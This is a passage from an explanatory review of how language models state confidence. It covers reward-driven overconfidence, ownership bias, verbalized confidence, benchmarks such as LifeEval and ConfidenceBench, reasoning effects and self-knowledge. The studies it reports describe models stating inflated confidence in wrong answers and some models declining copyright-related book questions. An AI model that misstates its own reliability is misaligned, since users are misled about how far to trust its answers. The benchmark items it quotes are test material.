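This is lowest when s equals q, so the logarithmic penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$qs+(1-q)(1-s)$$

The average reward is linear in s, the model's probability of choosing (A), so it is highest at s = 1 whenever q, the probability that (A) is right, is above 50%. If q is 80%, a model that chooses (A) 80% of the time earns 0.68 on average, and one that always chooses (A) earns 0.80. The second model gives better answers, but its probability of choosing (A) no longer shows how likely (A) is to be right.

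Real training methods limit how far the model can move in each step, but Xie and colleagues argue that repeated steps still push the probabilities towards certainty. DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. Its objective rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, but doesn't tie the probabilities to how often an answer is right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the overconfidence to preference training, and calls the underlying problem "preference collapse".

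### P(True) in recent models

The same sharpening affects P(True), because "true" and "false" are also answers that training can reward. Xie and colleagues tested a version of it on five open models that had gone through such training. After each answer, they asked the model whether it was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

$$\hat{c}=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

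If "Yes" has 60%, "No" has 15% and other words share the rest, the confidence is 80%. The prompts included no solved examples. The table shows the results on TriviaQA. The last column is the ECE each model would have had if it had always reported 100% confidence, which equals its error rate.

| TriviaQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.458 |
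| Qwen3-30B | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 | 0.280 |
| GLM-4 9B | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 | 0.395 |

The confidences separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they were poor probabilities. Gemma 3 4B was barely better calibrated than a model that is always certain. Xie and colleagues found that confidence tended to be near zero or near one, with a sudden jump between them.

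On GSM8K the ECE was much lower, for example 0.069 for Qwen3-4B. That low figure mostly reflects how easy the test was for the model, which answered 92.5% of the questions correctly and would have had an ECE of 0.075 by always reporting 100% confidence.

P(True) can fail even to rank a model's correct answers above its wrong ones. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), P(True) from Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The paper suggests reinforcement learning as a cause, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B went through the same kind of training and scored between 0.77 and 0.86 on the three tasks where Xie and colleagues used the yes-or-no question. The smaller model's size and the high sampling temperature may also have contributed.

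### The effect of labelling an answer as the model's own

Chat systems mark which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model, so a tuned model has the explicit sign of authorship that base models lack. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied whether this sign affects confidence in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

To separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, they first tested six open models on MMLU in their base and instruction-tuned versions, running the tuned versions with and without the format. With confidence read from the option letters, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it. Instruction tuning therefore caused more than four-fifths of the increase in ECE. It also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and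 the chat format added another 1.1.

P(True) also became worse, though by very different amounts. The table compares base models with tuned models in the chat format. For P(True), the researchers asked about each question's four options one at a time.

| ECE on MMLU | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
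| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 |

Only a quarter of the options are correct, so a model that gave every option a probability of about 90% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.655.

Next, they showed the tuned models a question with one of its options as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in the answer with P(True), with a percentage, or with a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. The open-model figures are averages over the six models.

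| Increase for "own" answers | Confidence, open models | ECE, open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points | 0.077 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points | 0.087 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points | 0.113 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise this as "up to 26% higher confidence" and an improvement in calibration of up to 26% when the answer appears as the user's. Both figures are percentage-point differences averaged across models for the method with the largest effect, so the difference for a single model can be larger. With phrases, the gap was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but only 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

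The result is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a tendency to agree with the user would raise the model's confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would make some sense if the model had chosen the answer itself, since models choose the right option more often than chance. In this test, however, the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, so the attribution carried no information about which was right.

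The bias also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. The average gap ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the test and the method. Part of the gap for percentages could come from wording, because one prompt uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer".

A user can apply the remedy in any chat system by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct. This lowers the model's confidence but does not remove the overconfidence that comes from training. The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and still between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

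Lower confidence also does not by itself make wrong answers easier to find, because it can reduce ECE without changing how the answers rank. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two labels, they generally saw no clear separation between the confidence of correct and incorrect answers.

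## Confidence stated in words and numbers

Stated confidence is often the only signal available to users of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies rarely give access to activations, many also withhold token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every question.

### Why a written percentage need not match an internal probability

A model writes "90%" one token at a time, like any other text. Suppose that after the word "Confidence:" the numbers 85, 90 and 95 have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Greedy decoding would write 90. The 50% is the probability of writing that number, and generation doesn't guarantee that the stated 90% equals the vote share, P(True) or the model's actual accuracy.

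Human text contains many examples of people expressing confidence, but people and language models are good and bad at different things. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. A model that copied human confidence would therefore be underconfident on some tasks and overconfident on others.

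Stated confidence also tends to cluster at certain values. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

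Stated confidence has one advantage in principle, which is that a written percentage can refer to a claim itself, whereas the claim's token probability is spread over its possible wordings. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether such percentages are accurate.

### Early experiments

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, either as a percentage or as one of five words. The training label was the model's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of two-digit multiplications right, every such answer would be labelled 30%, even an easy one like 10 × 10 = 100. The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction.

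They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a fixed confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, no better than the fixed confidence (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). What the model had learned therefore carried over to some new questions but not all. The model was also underconfident on the questions with several answers, which were much easier for it than its training questions.

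That experiment required training, but Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a prompt could be enough for models already trained on human preferences. They asked for an answer with a probability, several guesses with a probability each, or a phrase such as "almost certain". For comparison, they estimated the model's answer probabilities from ten samples, which amounts to using the vote share. The table shows their results for GPT-4.

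| ECE, GPT-4 | Vote share, ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for one guess helped a little on the two harder tests, and asking for four helped much more. Tian and colleagues liken this to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The result did not hold for every model. With one guess, Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.265 on SciQ, compared with 0.216 for its vote share.

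Part of stated confidence's advantage also came from how the two signals were scaled. After Tian and colleagues corrected both with a fitted temperature, GPT-4's Brier score on TriviaQA was slightly better for vote share (0.077) than for stated confidence in a single guess (0.084). On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was still much better (0.227 against 0.362).

A phrase such as "likely" must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured. Tian and colleagues first took the probabilities from a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-4 an ECE of 0.148 on SciQ. When they instead set each phrase's probability to the accuracy of the answers GPT-4 gave with it on a separate set of questions, ECE fell to 0.028. The phrases carried usable information about GPT-4's accuracy, but GPT-4 did not use them as people do.

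Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, tested a wider range of prompts on closed models. One prompt has the model break a problem into steps and give a confidence for each. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary, the models were often overconfident, but more capable models were better calibrated. The two 2023 studies are compatible, since a confidence estimate can be better calibrated than the alternatives and still be too high.

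### How the request changes the number

Later studies have continued to vary how models are asked for their confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on eight open models: asking for an answer and a percentage together, asking for a probability between 0 and 1, and asking for the confidence in a second message, after the model had answered. Using a percentage or a probability usually made little difference. Asking in a second message had large effects in both directions. It lowered ECE from 0.760 to 0.422 for Qwen2.5-14B on AIME problems, but raised it from 0.324 to 0.551 for DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, a set of short and obscure factual questions.

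Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had a model assess its own reasoning in a new session. In their example, a model dates a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. In the new session, they give the model the question, the reasoning and the answer, and ask it to identify flaws. It finds that the date rests on rough biographical guesses and lowers the confidence to 20%.

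On three hard tests, this kind of review reduced the average calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini and of DeepSeek-R1, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A neutral request to think about the reasoning slightly raised the average error across models, so the gain depended on asking for flaws, which presupposes that there are some. On SimpleQA, where every model was right less than 40% of the time, anything that lowers confidence will tend to reduce ECE, whether or not the flaws are real. On StrategyQA, which was easier for the models, the most critical version of the prompt slightly increased ECE.

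Percentages from different prompts are therefore not directly comparable. The ownership label likewise changes the percentage without changing the answer.

### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance to guard against trying many prompts and tests and reporting only the most striking results. They also listed where they had departed from the plan. For multiple-choice questions, each model had to write brief reasoning, an answer and a probability for every option. Average confidence in the chosen answer was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

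That nine-point gap is an average over very different results. The table shows five of the models' results on two of the six tests. One test consists of logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the other of reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

| Accuracy / average confidence (%) | LSAT logic | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 / 88.8 | 83.8 / 85.5 |
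| GPT-4o | 36.0 / 85.6 | 93.1 / 79.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3 / 71.4 | 98.8 / 82.6 |
| o3 | 96.5 / 81.5 | 97.7 / 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 / 98.0 | 98.8 / 92.7 |

GPT-4o was right far more often on the reading questions than on the puzzles, yet it was less confident on the reading questions. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the test. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them by 15 points. The overall gap also depends on the mix of tests, and an easy enough mix would have made the same models appear underconfident.

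The comparison covers only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply. The puzzle prompt also limited written reasoning to 100 words, which would mainly disadvantage models that do not reason before replying.

In a third test, HaluEval, the prompt supplies both a question and an answer, presents the answer as the model's own, and asks for the probability that it is correct. About half of the answers are deliberately false. Average confidence ranged from 54% for o3, close to the 52% of answers that were correct, to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted nearly every answer. Some of this overconfidence may be ownership bias, since the prompt attributes the answers to the model.

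### LifeEval

Most tests show researchers whether an answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to supply that probability. A typical question asks a model to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and to say how likely the guess is to fall within five years of the truth. The sex and minimum age vary, and the margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

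The answer comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance q(i) that a person who reaches age i will die at that age. For someone alive at age a, the chance of a death within r years of a guess k is

$$P(k,r \mid a)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q(i)\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q(j)\bigr)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and multiplying it by q(i) gives the chance of dying at age i. The sum covers every age within the margin, except those below a. It gives the true probability that the model's guess is right to within the margin, so a single reply is enough to show whether the stated confidence was too high.

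With a margin of one year, the hardest setting, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 points between the two settings, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their confidence also followed difficulty more closely. Michael and colleagues measured this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is near zero if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success and near one if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence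 hardly changed whether the margin was one year or twenty.

Some of this advantage may come from knowing the tables. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.5% from DeepSeek-R1 and 50% from o3. Prior knowledge cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the two Claude models in the reasoning group showed almost no such signs and still had ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063, lower than any chat model's.

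It is less clear that reasoning explains the rest. On the logic puzzles, the same two Claude models scored 42% and 45%, while the other three reasoning models scored at least 95%, so the Claude models may have run without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model in this study, scored 96.5%. The "reasoning" and "chat" labels may reflect how strong the models are as much as whether they reason before answering.

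LifeEval also tests only one kind of uncertainty. The question states the margin, so a model can work out that one year is a narrow target without examining its own knowledge. The question contains no similar clue when a model misremembers a fact.

### How noise produces a hard-easy pattern

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have observed it in people since the 1970s. Some explanations appeal to motives, such as a wish to seem competent, but noise can also produce the effect without any bias.

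Suppose that half of a model's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model classifies each question as easy or hard and is right 75% of the time. When it classifies a question as easy, its chance of success is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. When it classifies a question as hard, the chance is 60%. A model that reports these figures as its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

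The same answers can also be grouped by true difficulty. The model gives 80% confidence on three-quarters of the easy questions and 60% on the rest, so its average confidence is 75%, while its accuracy is 90%. On the hard questions, its average confidence is 65% and its accuracy is 50%. The model looks underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones, although its ECE over all the questions is zero.

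In general, a model that cannot see difficulty clearly should keep its reports closer to its average. If μ is average accuracy and q is the true chance of success on some group of questions, then in the simplest case the average report on that group is

$$\bar c(q)=\mu+k\,(q-\mu)$$

where k is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the noise grows. Overconfidence is then (1 − k)(μ − q), which is positive when q is below average and negative when it is above.

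A model that is well calibrated across everything people ask it will still look overconfident on a benchmark of hard questions, because it cannot fully detect their difficulty. A user who mostly asks hard questions should expect the same overconfidence, and should discount the model's confidence figures by more than its overall calibration suggests.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that noise does not explain all of their findings. In the example above, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%. On LifeEval, however, the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, so they were overconfident overall as well as too insensitive to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, and their remaining hard-easy effect was small.

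### ConfidenceBench

The newest models in these studies are in ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger ones since. Its 200 questions are private, which keeps them out of training data, and come in four groups of 50:

- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
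- Calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Questions about a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a given chapter.
- Questions that no model should be able to answer from knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The prompt calls for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. The table gives the average results for seven of the 15 models and for one human volunteer. The last column is the Brier score each would have had by always reporting its own overall accuracy.

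| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
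| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column helps to explain how Claude Opus 4.6 matched a more accurate model. Its confidence scored 0.079 better than giving every answer the same confidence would have, about twice the improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two models' calibration errors were fairly close, so most of the difference must come from Claude's confidence separating right answers from wrong ones better.

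It also shows that the chance baseline of 0.1875 is an odd standard of comparison. The baseline describes someone who guesses at random and knows it, and who is therefore fairly sure of being wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than that, but its confidence was clearly informative, since it did better than a constant report of the model's overall accuracy for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than such a constant report. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was harmful, because a user would have done better to ignore it and assume 55% for every answer. Most of its figures were near 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

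Later releases were not always better calibrated, as Flash-Lite shows, but the larger model in a family was better calibrated than the smaller one from the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. Its score at high effort was 0.121, which is too close to the standard-effort score to tell them apart.

The leading models were underconfident on the unanswerable questions. They tended to report 25% confidence, but their guesses were right considerably more often than that. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess, so the models may have been following that instruction instead of estimating their chances. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four groups of questions, so not every strong model shows the usual overconfidence.

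The comparison with people uses only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's score of 0.105 is within the run-to-run variation of the two best models, and another person could easily have scored higher or lower. Some of the other scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many of the book questions on copyright grounds, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused in 18.7% of its replies.

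The multiple-choice format is a larger limitation. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct, so a model that doesn't know the answer can default to 25% confidence. Open questions have no such known baseline, and the chance of guessing an obscure name or date may be close to zero.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A reasoning model that tries several approaches before it answers should have more evidence about how reliable the answer is, but the extra reasoning could also make it more confident in a wrong answer. Studies have found support for both effects.

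*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions from the same families, on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Higher accuracy does not explain every case. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

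To see where the improvement came from, the researchers stopped reasoning chains at 11 evenly spaced points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on, but the non-reasoning models' did not. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Removing the detours, so that the text led straight to the answer, raised expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain at all. Removing the part in which the model explicitly discussed its confidence raised it only to 0.063.

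A third edit removed only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". ECE rose to 0.109, while AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges seem to have lowered the confidence score the model wrote afterwards without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. This would be expected if stated confidence partly follows the tone of the preceding text.

Zeng and colleagues reached a more mixed result. Like Yoon and colleagues, they compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model from the same family that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning chains. The table shows figures from both studies, with the ordinary model first in each cell and the reasoning model second.

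| Test | Study | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GPQA Diamond | Zeng | 39.4 → 62.6 | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Zeng | 9.7 → 65.7 | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| FreshQA | Zeng | 35.2 → 36.3 | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
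| SimpleQA | Zeng | 5.3 → 7.3 | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

The two models are the same throughout, so the disagreement must come from the questions or the procedure. The reasoning model was better calibrated on four tests and worse on two, both of which test facts that it mostly could not recall. Yoon and colleagues note that this model rarely reports confidence below 55%. This does little harm on trivia, where it answers 73% of questions correctly, but it makes a large calibration error unavoidable on SimpleQA.

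ECE also fell for different reasons on different tests. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, as these models probably were on the hard tests. On AIME, the sum is 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model, so the reasoning model was probably no less confident. Its ECE was probably lower because it was right far more often, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. On TriviaQA, accuracy barely changed, so the improvement must have come from changes in the stated confidence. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, the higher AUROC is better evidence of improved judgement than the lower ECE.

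Mei and colleagues tested what happens when the same reasoning model reasons for longer. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of effort, and both accuracy and calibration improved with effort on average over five tests. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from the lowest level to the highest and ECE fell by 5.5 points. The exception was SimpleQA, where accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. Their abstract, however, states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

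The claim about overconfidence rests mainly on SimpleQA and on the questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy there is zero by selection, so ECE equals average confidence, and any general rise in confidence increases it, even one justified by better accuracy on the other questions. The finding still matters to users because extra reasoning did not make these models less confident in their persistent errors.

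The three studies agree more than their titles suggest. Reasoning improves calibration when it can change the answer or turn up evidence against it. It helps little when the model lacks the relevant fact, because reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned, and a longer search for reasons may make a guess look better supported. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue, by adding the word "Wait" at the end of its reasoning, did not reliably improve calibration further.

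Longer chains can come with lower confidence when the model sets their length. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that both accuracy and confidence fell as chains grew longer, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Models write more on questions that are harder for them, so this pattern reflects differences between questions. It doesn't contradict the rise in confidence that Mei and colleagues found when they increased the effort on the same questions.

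### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and calibration figures may not show a change in how often it does so. Zeng and colleagues counted the questions on SimpleQA and FreshQA that each model left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same family left 76. Among DeepSeek's large models, the number fell from 480 for DeepSeek-V3 to 81 for DeepSeek-R1.

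ECE covers only the questions that a model attempts, so a model that skips the hardest ones is scored on an easier set. To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues also compared models on the questions they had all attempted. At 14 billion parameters, reasoning training still raised ECE on these shared questions, from 0.598 to 0.692, while accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. On the questions that the ordinary model had skipped, the reasoning model was right only 2.4% of the time, so the ordinary model had been right to skip nearly all of them. The reasoning model's average confidence on these questions was over 70%, and its ECE was 0.718.

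The large models behaved differently. On shared questions, DeepSeek-R1 was both more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated (0.317 against 0.496). It was right on 11.4% of the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had skipped. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics or code recovered some of the calibration that the smaller models had lost on factual questions.

Training for reasoning does not always reduce refusals. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier results from OpenAI in which o1, a reasoning model, left more factual questions unanswered than GPT-4o and was also better calibrated. They suggest that the drop in refusals may be a weakness of how developers currently train open reasoning models, which would make it avoidable.

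## Predicting success before answering, and whether this is self-knowledge

A model that declines a question it would have got wrong has in effect predicted its own failure. Vote share and P(True) can't be used to make that prediction before answering, because both need an answer to assess. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for the "probability that I know" the answer.

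### How P(IK) works

P(IK) estimates how often a model would answer a question correctly if it sampled at temperature 1. To get training data, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and marked the answers. If 20 were right, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output that turns its activations at the last token of the question into a probability. They then trained the whole model on these labels with a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for a question with 20 right answers out of 30 is about 67%. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains.

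The label records whether the model answered correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knew the answer. Owain Evans, who commented on a draft, suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75% even if it didn't know what a composite number is.

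On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC here measures how well the score separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest. A harder test was whether a model trained only on trivia could predict its success at other tasks. The table compares this model with one trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

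| AUROC / Brier score | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing words in passages | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Trivia training carried over to every task to some extent, and larger models generalised better. Calibration carried over much less well. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very accurately, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. Since the ranking was nearly right, most of that difference must come from predictions that were too high or too low overall. On missing words, the trivia-trained model predicted a low chance of success for almost every question, and its Brier score of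 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

The trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, but the model with broader training was overconfident on GSM8K. Anyone using P(IK) on a new kind of question would therefore have to check it against marked answers first, rather than assume it was underconfident.

### Sources and hints

P(IK) also responded to information absent from its training questions. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Adding a relevant article also raised P(IK) on average across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, probably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

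On GSM8K problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution as a hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it. These results rule out a predictor that has merely memorised which trivia topics go badly. They do not show that the predictor has learned about this particular model, since an article containing the answer would make the question easier for almost any model.

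### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

The same doubt applies to P(IK) as a whole. Some questions are hard for every model, and a predictor that had learned to recognize them would get a high AUROC with no information about the model it was predicting. Kadavath and colleagues raised this explanation themselves.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer on waking. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

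They applied this test to sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

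The outsider, when the prediction is about correctness, is a second model that sees the same question. A model has privileged knowledge if it can predict something about its own success that the second model cannot.

Kadavath and colleagues looked for self-knowledge using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. They trained each to predict P(IK), then examined the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

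| Average P(IK) | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to its own successes than to the other's. Shared difficulty can't explain that pattern, because it would push both models' scores in the same direction. But the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 points, and they may arise because each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. An outsider trained on one model's record could also have learned which topics that model is good at, without any access to its internals.

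In a second experiment, they trained both models on both records. If a model has privileged knowledge, it should learn its own record better than the other model does. Both models reached an AUROC of 0.863 on A's record, but on B's record, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

This is hard to read because one model may simply be a better predictor of everything. Write s(p, t) for the AUROC of predictor p on target t, and suppose that general skill adds the same amount whichever model is the target. Skill then cancels out of

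$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(s(A,A)-s(B,A)\bigr)+\bigl(s(B,B)-s(A,B)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

which is the average advantage of predicting oneself. For these two models it is 0.013. An advantage that small could easily be a chance difference between training runs, so the experiment left the question open.

### Predicting another model's success

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with newer and larger models. They trained each predictor on one model's record of right and wrong answers to roughly 10,000 MMLU questions, then tested it on about 3,500 other questions. For each question, they asked the predictor whether a named model would answer correctly and took the probability of "yes" as its prediction.

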